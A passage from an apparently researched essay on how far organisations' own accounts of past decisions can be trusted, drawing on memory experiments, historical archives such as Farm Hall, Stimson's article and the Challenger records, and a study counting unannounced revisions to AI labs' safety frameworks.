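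Talking about only successes or only failures changed what people believed about their whole list of classes. Those who had talked about successes thought that 61.8% of the classes were successes, and those who had talked about failures gave a figure 16.5 percentage points lower. Both groups had written the list themselves and knew why they had discussed only part of it, but they barely adjusted for this. When Conlon let people choose their topic, 44.6% wanted to discuss only successes and 10.0% only failures. Many said they just liked thinking about times when things had gone well. Hardly anyone mentioned that the conversation might affect their memory, even among those Conlon had warned that they would later be paid for accurate beliefs.

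The participants seldom remembered a failure as a success. When they named a class a second time, they put it in the same group as before in 93% of cases. Their picture of the past was wrong because it was incomplete, and a lab's could be too. OpenAI's staff have told the story of GPT-2 in blog posts, interviews and a podcast panel, and each telling makes it easier to remember. People are less likely to give talks about an evaluation that a team skipped for lack of time. After some years, staff who sincerely try to list the lab's safety decisions might get every entry right but include far too high a proportion of good decisions.

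Critics also rehearse their accounts. A former employee who has described the same two bad decisions to a dozen reporters will remember those decisions best and may come to think of them as typical.

### Selfish choices

Safety decisions often involve a conflict between what is good for the company and what is good for other people, and people may remember such decisions differently from how they remember a ranking. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 3,190 people in all. Each participant divided money five times between themselves and an anonymous partner. In a later surprise test, the researchers paid participants for accurately recalling how much they had given on average.

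In the first experiment, with 109 people, the less generous half remembered giving more than they had, while the more generous half didn't. But the difference between the two halves wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers suspected that they had split people in the wrong way, because someone who gives little may see nothing wrong with it. In the next two experiments, they asked everyone, before the first choice, how much it would be fair to give.

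In the second and third experiments, people who gave less than they had called fair later remembered giving more than they had. They made up 69 of 234 participants in the second experiment and 143 of 604 in the third. The others showed no bias, including those who gave little but thought little was fair. The effect was moderate in the second experiment, at 0.54 standard deviations, and smaller in the third, at 0.30.

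Carlson and colleagues found that people who gave more than they thought fair didn't tend to remember giving less. They should have if people who couldn't remember just assumed that they had met their own standard of fairness. In their last pair of experiments, the researchers had new participants repeat the exact choices of earlier ones and told them that they weren't responsible for the results, and the misremembering disappeared. The numbers to remember were the same, so the difference must have come from whether people felt that the choices were theirs.

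Many participants did not make these errors. In the third experiment, where the bonus shrank with every percentage point of error, 79 of the 143 people who had fallen short of their own standard still remembered correctly. In PsyPost's *selfish people misremember their actions and think they were more generous*, one of the researchers stressed that most participants did what they thought was right and remembered it accurately. He added that all the participants came from the United States and Switzerland.

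A lab that publishes a safety framework declares its standard in advance, as the participants did. If its leaders remember in the same way, their accounts should be least reliable where the lab fell short of the framework. Leaders of a lab that promised very little could remember its lax decisions accurately. The result about responsibility suggests interviewing people who watched a decision without making it, such as a note-taker or an engineer on another team, although they may know less about the reasons for it.

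A related and better-known finding, which Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino called "unethical amnesia", should carry little weight. They reported in 2016 that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear than their other memories. Part of their evidence came from people who had only imagined cheating, and Stanley and colleagues tried to replicate that part and failed. Even if the effect is real, it wouldn't tell an outsider much about a lab's account, because, as Carlson and colleagues point out, the vividness of a memory doesn't show whether it is accurate. Someone with a faint memory of a rushed release might say "I don't recall", which is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone about what happened. Carlson and colleagues' own experiments measured the direction of memory errors and don't depend on Kouchaki and Gino's finding.

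### John Dean and the White House tapes

A lab's decisions mostly take place in conversation, which is harder to check than rankings or sums of money. The best-known comparison of remembered conversations with a recording concerns John Dean, counsel to President Richard Nixon. In June 1973, Dean testified to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary of the Democratic Party's offices and the White House's attempts to cover up its involvement. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings. He had written it without notes or a diary, using newspaper clippings to work out what he had been doing at each point. Soon afterwards, the committee learned that Nixon had been secretly recording conversations in his office.

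Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with transcripts of two of the meetings. Neisser separated memory for detail, such as exact words, from memory for gist, the sense of what people said and the order of their ideas. Dean told the senators that his mind was "not a tape recorder" but that he could recall the gist of a conversation.

The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, the day a grand jury indicted only seven men, none of them senior. According to Dean, Nixon began by saying that his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him posted on Dean's work. Nixon then said Dean had done a good job and that he was pleased the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the seven. Dean said he replied that others had done harder things and that the matter might one day unravel. Hardly any of this is in the transcript. Nixon did compliment Dean later in the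 meeting, in a striking phrase about "putting your fingers in the leaks", which Dean didn't remember. Dean also told Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down", which contradicts the warning he later described.

So Dean got both the detail and the gist of the meeting wrong, but he was right that Nixon knew about the cover-up. Nixon showed no surprise when Dean and Haldeman discussed it openly in front of him. Neisser thought Dean was describing the meeting as it should have gone, with himself at the centre and wise enough to see trouble coming. He doubted that Dean was lying, partly because the real conversation was just as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described.

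Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 better, when he told Nixon in private how serious the situation had become. He got the gist of the first hour right, but he had prepared that hour as a report, and Neisser thinks he probably went on rehearsing it afterwards. Haldeman then joined them for about 45 minutes, which Dean's testimony barely mentions. Nixon said repeatedly at this meeting that he could find a million dollars to pay the burglars. Dean remembered the offer but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier. He did warn Nixon about a "cancer" on the presidency, but in his testimony he added that it would kill the president if nobody removed it.

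Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's account of the September meeting. They feel like memories of one event but represent something that happened many times. Dean had been in many conversations in which people took the cover-up for granted. He reported that general situation correctly, but as a particular scene that never took place.

Similarly, a lab's leaders might correctly remember that they worried about misuse all winter but be wrong about every meeting and remark they cite to illustrate it. An outsider could reasonably give some credit to the general claim, especially if other people remember the same thing, and still refuse to rely on any quoted sentence without a record of it. However, disputes about safety decisions often depend on what happened in one meeting, such as whether somebody raised a particular test result before the launch.

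Dean's false memory of a warning is especially relevant because critics and executives both like to say that they saw a problem coming. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate what one knew beforehand, by asking people to recall the forecasts they had made before political events. A former employee who remembers warning colleagues about a model that later caused harm needs a dated message to support the claim, and so does an executive who remembers planning for the harm.

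Careful questioning did less to expose Dean's errors than one might hope. Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words. Dean admitted he couldn't recall one remark, then agreed that another was close to the exact language, though Nixon had said nothing like it. He also insisted he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks the exchange may have made Dean more credible overall.

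Neisser studied only one man's memory of two meetings, and that man, John Dean, was in serious legal trouble at the time. Neisser also chose the case knowing that later trials had vindicated Dean. The case therefore shows that a witness can be wrong about conversations but right about the larger situation, not how often that happens. Other people may remember their conversations just as badly and be wrong about the larger situation too.

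### From one person's memory to a company's statement

These studies all report on individuals. Golden's executives were describing their firms, but each answered alone, to a researcher, with no public to persuade. A lab's statement usually has several authors, who can look things up and know that lawyers will read the draft, so applying the findings to such a statement requires some assumptions.

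Applying these findings to AI labs assumes that the people writing a lab's account rely on memory. Huffman's managers would have made almost no errors with the ranking table in front of them, and a lab's staff can check a release date in seconds. The error rates in these experiments are therefore probably too high for claims about well-documented events, provided that somebody checks the records. They are more relevant to claims about motives, because the reasons for a decision may never have been written down. Similarly, Dean's newspaper clippings helped him reconstruct when things had happened but didn't record what anyone had said in the room.

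Errors in a jointly written account partly cancel if they are independent, but not if they point the same way. Suppose each person's recollection is off by a common amount *b* plus an independent random amount with standard deviation *s*. The average of *n* recollections has a random error of *s*/√*n*, but it is still off by *b*. With nine authors, the random error falls to a third and the bias is unchanged, even though agreement among nine people makes the account look more trustworthy. For the managers in Huffman's study, *b* was more than 30 places.

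There is a little evidence on whether people's memories protect their employer's image as they protect their own. Huffman and colleagues asked managers to recall several components of their score, one of which depended on the performance of all the stores in their area, typically five to ten. Managers remembered that component most accurately, and their errors on it were the least lopsided. The researchers call this only suggestive, but if it holds more widely, people should remember a company's record more fairly than their own. A lab's founder or head of safety may see little difference between the two. An employee who joined last year and drafts a blog post about the lab's past decisions has less reason to misremember them, but has to rely mostly on what the founder and the head of safety say.

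None of these researchers tested how legal review changes an account. A lawyer who compares a draft with the files should catch wrong dates and invented remarks, but may also advise cutting a true sentence because someone could quote it in a lawsuit, or replacing a definite reason with a vague one that nobody can disprove. Legal review would then make the statement more accurate but less complete, and an outsider who checked only the remaining sentences would rate it too highly.

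## Historical accounts checked against archives opened later

Historians have compared many public accounts of past decisions with papers or recordings that became available decades later. Several people often drafted and edited each account, so these accounts resemble an AI lab's statement more closely than a store manager's memory of a ranking does.

### Source criticism

Historians use a method called source criticism, which weighs a source by its origin, its closeness to events, its maker's interests and its independence from other sources. They first ask who made a record, when and for whom. A diary entry, a funding request and a magazine article may all describe the same meeting, but the applicant has a reason to exaggerate the project's prospects, and the magazine writer knows how events turned out.

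Historians then compare the record with others that don't depend on it. Two memoirs by colleagues who read each other's drafts are little better evidence than one. Historians also ask what the archive lacks, because people may have settled the matter by telephone, or a clerk may have kept only what seemed important at the time.

*Research Strategies for Organizational History* (Rowlinson, Hassard and Decker, 2014) describes reading an organisation's documents "against the grain", which means using them to learn something their writers weren't trying to convey. For example, an engineer's request for more computing time to finish a safety test also shows that the test was unfinished when the request was made.

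### The German physicists and Farm Hall

During the Second World War, a group of German scientists, the best known of whom was Werner Heisenberg, studied whether nuclear fission could be used to power machines or make bombs. They built neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Heisenberg published an account of the project in November 1946, and *Nature* printed an English version, *Research in Germany on the Technical Application of Atomic Energy*, the following year. Near the end, he gave sound practical reasons for the lack of a bomb. But *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (Walker, 1990) shows that his last paragraph also claimed the physicists had tried from the start to keep control of the project and had used their influence to steer it away from weapons. Ten years after Heisenberg's account appeared, the journalist Robert Jungk turned that claim into a story of active conspiracy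 in his bestseller *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*.

Many people expected the Farm Hall transcripts to settle the matter. The British held ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, from July 1945 and secretly recorded them, but the government didn't release the transcripts until 1992. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* reproduces long extracts from 6 and 7 August 1945, when the men learned of the bombing of Hiroshima.

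That evening, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had not built a bomb "because all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, who co-discovered fission, replied that he didn't believe that. Erich Bagge later told Kurt Diebner in private that the claim was absurd because, while it might be true of Weizsäcker, it was "not for all of us". Heisenberg said he had never thought they would make a bomb and had privately been glad to be working on a reactor. He also said they wouldn't have had the "moral courage" to ask the government in the spring of 1942 for 120,000 workers.

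The transcripts are first-hand evidence of how the scientists arrived at their account of the decision, but they were recorded more than three years after the German army made it. The scientists didn't know about the microphones, but they were already thinking about an audience. Walther Gerlach, who had run the project at the end of the war, warned his colleagues not to tell the two English officers that the scientists should have done more.

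On 8 August, all ten signed a memorandum by Heisenberg and Gerlach. Its key passage, quoted in Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), gave a technical reason for not building a bomb, which was that Germany had not seemed to have the means. Bagge wrote in his diary that their agreed story, that they had worked on reactors and not bombs, had considerable but not complete support. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), Bagge and Diebner later published a doctored version of this diary. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's "best physicists" didn't "lift a finger" to help separate the uranium needed for a bomb. The published entries suggested that nobody had thought seriously about building one.

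Critics of the story often cite Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on uranium. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* (1995) quotes a 1959 letter in which Laue called the story a *Lesart*, or version, that the others had developed over meals under Weizsäcker's lead, and said he "did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view". But in a letter to his son on 7 August 1945, which Walker quotes, Laue wrote that "basically none of us" had wanted to put such a weapon into Hitler's hands. The letters don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can want to keep a weapon from Hitler for political rather than ethical reasons. Still, the earlier letter makes Laue look less like a detached observer of the others' excuses.

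The scientists' memories of the war also differed. Talking in private six years after a meeting on 8 September 1939, they disagreed about how many of those present had wanted to go ahead. Bagge recalled that everyone had, but Weizsäcker replied that half had been against it. Paul Harteck said that a third of those who understood the subject had opposed it, along with everyone who didn't understand it.

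Wartime documents are better evidence of the decision than any of these conversations. Walker describes a 150-page report to Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office. The report strongly recommended an industrial effort even though a bomb was a distant prospect. Army Ordnance decided against it because Germany was short of resources and its military situation had become urgent. The scientists didn't hide the possibility of a bomb. According to Physics Today, Heisenberg explained the essential physics of a bomb accurately in a talk to officials on 26 February 1942.

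Heisenberg's 1946 article attributed the decision to a June 1942 meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in which Heisenberg had played a large part, but Army Ordnance had made the decision more than half a year earlier. Walker also compared the article with a surviving draft, which stated plainly that a reactor could produce material for nuclear explosives. The published version was vaguer and added that nobody had discussed how to do this in practice. Walker thinks a colleague probably found the draft too explicit. An AI lab's drafts could similarly reveal which true sentences somebody removed before publication.

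Most historians no longer accept the story that German scientists conspired to deny Hitler an atomic bomb, but the Farm Hall transcripts were not the main reason. Mark Walker had already rejected this story in a 1989 book, three years before the transcripts were released. He concluded that officials and scientists had thought a bomb would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. Historians generally took the transcripts as confirmation.

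The argument about Heisenberg continued after the transcripts were released. In 1993 the writer Thomas Powers portrayed him as a resister who had denied Hitler the bomb, and in 1998 the historian Paul Lawrence Rose used the same transcripts to argue that Heisenberg was morally equivalent to the worst Nazis. Weizsäcker said in 1993 that the transcripts confirmed everything the scientists had said publicly.

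One of Heisenberg's mistakes has been interpreted in opposite ways. On the night of 6 August, he told Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of pure uranium-235. He reasoned that the explosion required about 80 successive rounds of fission, and that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between one fission and the next. A neutron changing direction at random 80 times ends up about √80 × 6, or 54, centimetres from its starting point, so he took that as the radius of the bomb. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a ball of uranium that size would weigh 13 tons, and that the method was also wrong. They conclude that he had never understood bomb physics in depth, so he can't have been withholding a bomb that he knew how to make. The physicist Hans Bethe, whom *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes, thought that the mistake and Heisenberg's later correction of it proved that he had not worked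 on a bomb. Both could be right, since a man who thought a bomb was out of reach had little reason to do the calculation carefully. Hahn also reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms, so it is uncertain how little he understood during the war.

Historians also disagree about who invented the moral story. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, blames Jungk for embellishing what Heisenberg told him. Heisenberg had written to Jungk that he didn't want to be misunderstood as having resisted Hitler, and Jungk left this out when he printed part of the letter. Gottstein had worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years, so he was well informed but hardly neutral. The letter supports Gottstein's view, but the last paragraph of the 1946 article counts against it, because Heisenberg had published that article a decade before Jungk's book.

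The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, Heisenberg's most prominent critic, made errors too. He had tracked down the German scientists for American intelligence, and his parents had died at Auschwitz. Goudsmit claimed that the Germans thought a bomb was just a reactor out of control. Walker found that this was wrong. He attributes the original error to sloppy research, but says Goudsmit later refused to retract it.

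The Farm Hall archive has large gaps. The British recorded on shellac discs, which they resurfaced and reused. They transcribed only what they thought useful, mostly technical talk, and kept the German wording of only a few passages. A reader can't hear whether Weizsäcker said "on principle" earnestly or bitterly, and tone would help most in judging motive.

### Stimson's article on the atomic bomb

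Henry Stimson was Secretary of War when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) promised "an exact description of our thoughts and actions" based on the records and his own "clear recollection". He wrote that an advisory committee had considered giving Japan a detailed warning or a demonstration but had rejected both as impractical. He also wrote that he had been told an invasion of Japan might cause "over a million casualties" among American forces alone. Long extracts from his diary and wartime memoranda made the article look well documented.

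Stimson had help with the article. According to History News Network, the idea came from James Conant, the president of Harvard, who had helped oversee the bomb project and wanted to quell public doubts. Stimson's assistant Harvey Bundy supplied a memorandum, Bundy's son McGeorge wrote most of the text, and several officials edited it, including General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. So a first-person text based on one man's "clear recollection" was partly the work of other people with reputations to protect, though this doesn't make any statement in it false. A post signed by a lab's chief executive may also be partly the work of others.

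The historian Martin Sherwin argued that the article's main fault was what it left out. Stimson often discussed in his diary the idea that a dramatic use of the bomb would help to control Stalin after the war, but his article gave saving American lives as the only motive. Sherwin also complained that Stimson did not discuss intercepted messages showing that Japan had been trying to surrender conditionally since June. This second criticism is somewhat overstated, because Stimson did tell readers that Japan had made "tentative proposals" to the Soviet Union for a negotiated peace. He dismissed them as vague and said Japan wanted to keep important conquered territory. Because he left out the intercepts, readers couldn't judge whether he had described the proposals fairly.

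The casualty figure has caused the longest argument. In *A Post-War Myth*, Barton Bernstein (1986) attacked the popular claim that the bomb had saved half a million American lives. Mises Wire reports that he relied on military planners' estimates from 15 June 1945, which put American deaths at 25,000, 40,000 or 46,000 for three different invasion plans. When a layman suggested half a million deaths earlier that month, army planners replied that this was "entirely too high".

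These figures are for deaths, while Stimson wrote of casualties, which include the wounded and missing. For the plan with 40,000 deaths, the planners also expected about 150,000 wounded, according to Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb*. That makes about 190,000 casualties, less than a fifth of Stimson's million. Comparing his figure with the 40,000 deaths alone would greatly exaggerate the gap.

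Later documents helped Stimson's side. In May 1945 former president Herbert Hoover wrote a memo warning that an invasion could kill 500,000 to one million Americans. Bernstein had said there was no proof President Truman ever saw it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited* describes newly found papers showing that Truman read it and ordered his senior advisers to respond in writing. According to the historian D. M. Giangreco, none of these civilian advisers objected to the estimate. So senior officials had seen very high figures before the bombing, and Stimson or his drafters need not have invented theirs in 1947. But Hoover's memo doesn't show that military planners endorsed such a figure.

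Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invasion That Didn't Happen* argues that wartime estimates usually assumed too few Japanese troops. If so, an invasion might have been far bloodier than the planners expected. That is relevant to the lesson claim that the bomb saved lives, but not to the event claim about what Stimson had been told in July 1945. Participants in this dispute often use evidence about one claim as if it settled the other.

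The records also raise doubts about the word "decision" in Stimson's title. Malloy (2009) writes in *Four Days in May* that it is unclear exactly when Truman decided to use the bomb. The closest thing to a presidential directive is an order that the acting army chief of staff sent on 25 July. Historians may have no record of a single deliberate choice because there wasn't one. A lab's account of the day it "decided" to release a model could also falsely suggest a single deliberate choice if the release had been scheduled for months and nobody stopped it.

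Later writers relied on Stimson's article. A US Army (1957) history called it the "first authoritative explanation" of the decision, so that history is not independent support for everything in the article.

### Pasteur's notebooks

Louis Pasteur's disputed public statements were about his vaccine experiments. In May 1881, at Pouilly-le-Fort near Paris, he vaccinated sheep against anthrax in front of an audience and later injected both them and an unvaccinated group with live anthrax. Nearly all the vaccinated sheep lived, and the unvaccinated sheep died. Pasteur let people believe that he had made the vaccine by his published method of weakening the bacteria by exposing them to oxygen in the air.

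Pasteur asked his family to keep his laboratory notebooks private, and historians couldn't study them until the 1970s. The historian Gerald Geison used them in *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995). The notebooks show that the vaccine used at Pouilly-le-Fort was made by a different method, developed by Pasteur's assistant Charles Chamberland, who had treated the bacteria with potassium dichromate. This was closer to the approach of a rival, the veterinarian Henri Toussaint, who had used another antiseptic. Pasteur's nephew and former assistant Adrien Loir had revealed the substitution in the 1930s, but few people noticed until historians could check his story against the notebooks.

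Geison made a more serious charge about rabies. In July 1885, Pasteur arranged for Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old boy bitten by a rabid dog, to receive a series of increasingly strong injections. He later reported that he had already made fifty dogs immune without a failure. According to Geison, the notebooks show that Pasteur had begun testing this sequence on dogs only about six weeks before treating Meister, that the tests were unfinished, and that he had not tried it on dogs that were already infected. Pasteur had also treated two earlier patients without reporting them, a man who may not have had rabies and a girl who died.

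The biologist Max Perutz defended Pasteur in his review *The Pioneer Defended* (1995). He argued that Geison had inflated minor discrepancies into misconduct, that Pasteur's vaccines worked, and that Meister was in mortal danger when Pasteur agreed to help. Perutz did not accept every scientist's account of his own conduct. In *War on Heisenberg*, in the London Review of Books, he recalled that Heisenberg told him in 1947 that he had never wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Perutz believed him until he read Goudsmit's book.

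Perutz's points are mostly about whether Pasteur acted well. A doctor might reasonably have treated Meister on incomplete evidence, because untreated rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear. That doesn't make Pasteur's description of the evidence complete. Similarly, the anthrax vaccine protected the sheep, but scientists who tried to copy it from his public statements would have used the wrong method. A model turning out to be safe doesn't show that the lab accurately described the tests it ran before release.

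A laboratory notebook is unusually good evidence of what a scientist did, because the scientist needs it to be accurate to continue the work. It is less useful for showing why Pasteur kept quiet. He may have wanted to deny Toussaint credit or protect a commercial lead, or he may have thought the difference unimportant because he expected to perfect the oxygen method soon.

### The Challenger launch

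The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals (O-rings) in a joint of one booster rocket, and hot gas leaked through. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. After a presidential commission published these facts, a common explanation was that NASA's managers, under pressure to stay on schedule, had knowingly broken safety rules.

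This account came mostly from outsiders, and it was unflattering to the organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan accepted it at first and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she worked through the huge collection of NASA documents that the investigation had left in the US National Archives, along with transcripts of investigators' interviews. Her idea of structural secrecy came out of this research.

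Vaughan changed her mind after reading the documents. For example, managers had repeatedly "waived" a restriction on launching. She had to learn that a waiver in NASA's procedures was a formal decision that the rules allowed, with written technical reasons, although the word sounds like ignoring a rule. Similarly, an outsider who finds "exception granted" in a lab's leaked messages can't tell whether it means a breach or a routine step without knowing the lab's procedures.

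Vaughan then traced how engineers had treated O-ring damage from 1981 onwards. When they first found damage that the design was not supposed to allow, they investigated it, calculated that there was still a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Having accepted this damage, they saw similar damage as normal, and they could accept somewhat worse damage by slightly extending the earlier argument. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986, engineers and managers had years of signed analyses supporting their belief that the joint was safe enough to fly.

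In Vaughan's account, the managers made a disastrous mistake but didn't knowingly break the rules and risk the crew's lives. The records cleared them of the charge that many outsiders had found most plausible, but didn't clear NASA as an organisation. Her explanation is in some ways more worrying, because replacing a few managers would not have fixed the problem.

Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who had opposed the launch from inside Thiokol, never accepted such a mild view of the managers and continued to hold them responsible for overriding the engineers' advice. The archive can't fully settle this disagreement, because nobody recorded the teleconference on the eve of the launch or the private discussion in which Thiokol's managers changed their position. The engineers' charts survive, but the rest comes from testimony given after seven astronauts had died. Signed waivers are also weaker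 evidence than they look if procedures no longer matched practice. They show that people followed the required steps, but Vaughan needed interviews and technical papers to argue that those people also believed the reasons they gave.

### Why famous reversals don't give an error rate

These four cases can't show that public accounts of important decisions are usually wrong, because the cases became famous because the original accounts were overturned. A historian whose archival research confirms a company's account will have trouble finding a publisher.

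Selective publication can make accounts look much less reliable than they are. Suppose historians gain access to the archives behind 200 public accounts, of which 20 are seriously wrong. If they write up 90% of the wrong accounts and 10% of the right ones, they will publish 18 comparisons of each kind. Half of the published comparisons will then show a seriously wrong account, even though only 10% of the 200 accounts are seriously wrong.

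Missing records can bias the result in the other direction. If the documents that would disprove half of the wrong accounts were lost by accident or destroyed by a company, those ten accounts will look accurate. With the same publishing habits, historians would write up nine reversals and 19 apparent confirmations, so reversals would make up about a third of the published cases. Nobody knows the real sizes of these two biases, so readers can't simply correct for them.

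The archives that open are unusual. Goudsmit's intelligence mission seized many of the German scientists' reports at the end of the war. The Challenger papers are public because a disaster led to a presidential investigation. Pasteur's grandson gave the notebooks to the French national library, and Stimson, a statesman, kept a diary. Ordinary decisions that turned out well at private companies would seldom leave such records. Access also comes in stages. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), Reed's review of Walker's latest book, lists sources that became available after Walker's first book in 1989, including institute papers returned from Russia and Heisenberg's letters to his wife.

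New documents can also be weaker evidence than people hoped. In 2002 the Niels Bohr Archive released drafts of letters in which Bohr disputed Heisenberg's version of their wartime meeting in Copenhagen. Bohr wrote them at least 16 years after the meeting, so they gave historians another late recollection, and the archive's director advised caution.

To estimate how often labs' accounts are wrong, a researcher would have to choose which decisions to check before seeing the files, for instance every major model release in a given year. The researcher would then have to report the result for every decision, including those where the account and the records agreed and those where the records were missing.

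## Comparing published safety frameworks with the labs' descriptions of their changes

Researchers can check every revision of a published safety framework, including the uneventful ones, without waiting for an archive to open. A lab that revises its framework usually publishes a description of the changes with the new text, and anyone who kept the old text can compare the two versions to check that description. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) made this comparison for the twelve AI developers that had published frameworks.

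Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of developers' safety frameworks, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. He then traced 12 revisions by seven developers and classified 710 commitments by what happened to each. He counts as a commitment any statement that ties the developer to a practice, however loosely, so both "we may" and "we must" qualify. He counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or how it will respond to a test result.

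For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn by reading only the developer's account of the revision. A change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for instance, wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change is partly announced if the developer names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but doesn't say how it changed. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and said in its announcement only that it had "sharpened" such definitions. A change is silent if the developer doesn't refer to it at all in its account. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The next version left outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI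 didn't mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as failures and the lenient version doesn't:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 unannounced. That means 67% were not fully announced (the strict rate) and 31% were not announced at all (the lenient rate). One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

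### How much the labs left out

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
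| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | no account | no account | no account | undefined | undefined |

The differences between labs are less certain than they look in the table. Microsoft's 86% is based on only 21 changes, and Zhu's 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 95%. Google DeepMind's two revisions differ from each other by more than most labs differ from one another. Longer accounts weren't reliably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest of the eight, at 14,274 words, but left out 27 changes entirely.

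xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published no account of any of its four revisions. Its rate is therefore undefined, so a ranking of labs by silent revision rate would omit the one that explained the least. In June 2026, for example, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Counting each new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to 48% of all material changes. But a count of commitments can't show whether a new promise to publish a report makes up for dropping a promise to withhold a dangerous model.

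Labs were also less forthcoming about weakenings than strengthenings. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap too small to be meaningful. So labs mentioned the subject of the change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to disclose that a commitment had been weakened than that one had been strengthened.

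Zhu thinks the vague entries fit structural secrecy, since the people who write a changelog may know a revision's themes better than its details. He thinks the difference between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. He doesn't infer any intent to hide things. Much of the difference comes from one revision, Google DeepMind's 3.1, in which all six weakenings but only two of the ten strengthenings were silent. Without that revision, the gap shrinks to 69% of weakenings against 59% of strengthenings.

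### Weaknesses of the study

Nobody except Zhu checked the coding independently. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu decided the doubtful cases. Further runs of Claude repeated the work as a check. The runs agreed, which shows that Claude applies the rules consistently, but a lawyer or a policy analyst might apply them differently.

Even the Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a lab had announced a change. On a sample, two of them scored about 0.6 for agreement with him, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, the same distinction that produces the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. The lenient rate was also unstable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed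 cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%.

Anthropic is one of the developers in the study, so any bias in Claude towards its maker could distort the comparison between labs. The results reflect poorly on Anthropic, since 93% of its changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 weakened them, but some borderline coding decisions were in its favour. For example, version 3.0 dropped a promise to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in certain circumstances. Zhu first coded this as partly announced, because Anthropic's post discussed loosening its unilateral commitments in general without mentioning this one. After Claude's repeat runs, he changed it to announced. He has published the coding sheets, so a person or another company's model could check such decisions.

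The rates also depend on how the coder divides the text into changes. Suppose a lab makes two changes and announces one, so the silent rate is 50%. If the coder splits the unannounced change into three, the rate rises to 75%, although the documents are the same. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, treating a section as announced if the lab had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

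Finally, the study doesn't compare AI labs with other industries. Airlines or drug companies might leave out just as much when they describe changes to their policies, in which case the 64% figure would reflect how companies write changelogs more than anything specific to AI labs.

### Redlines

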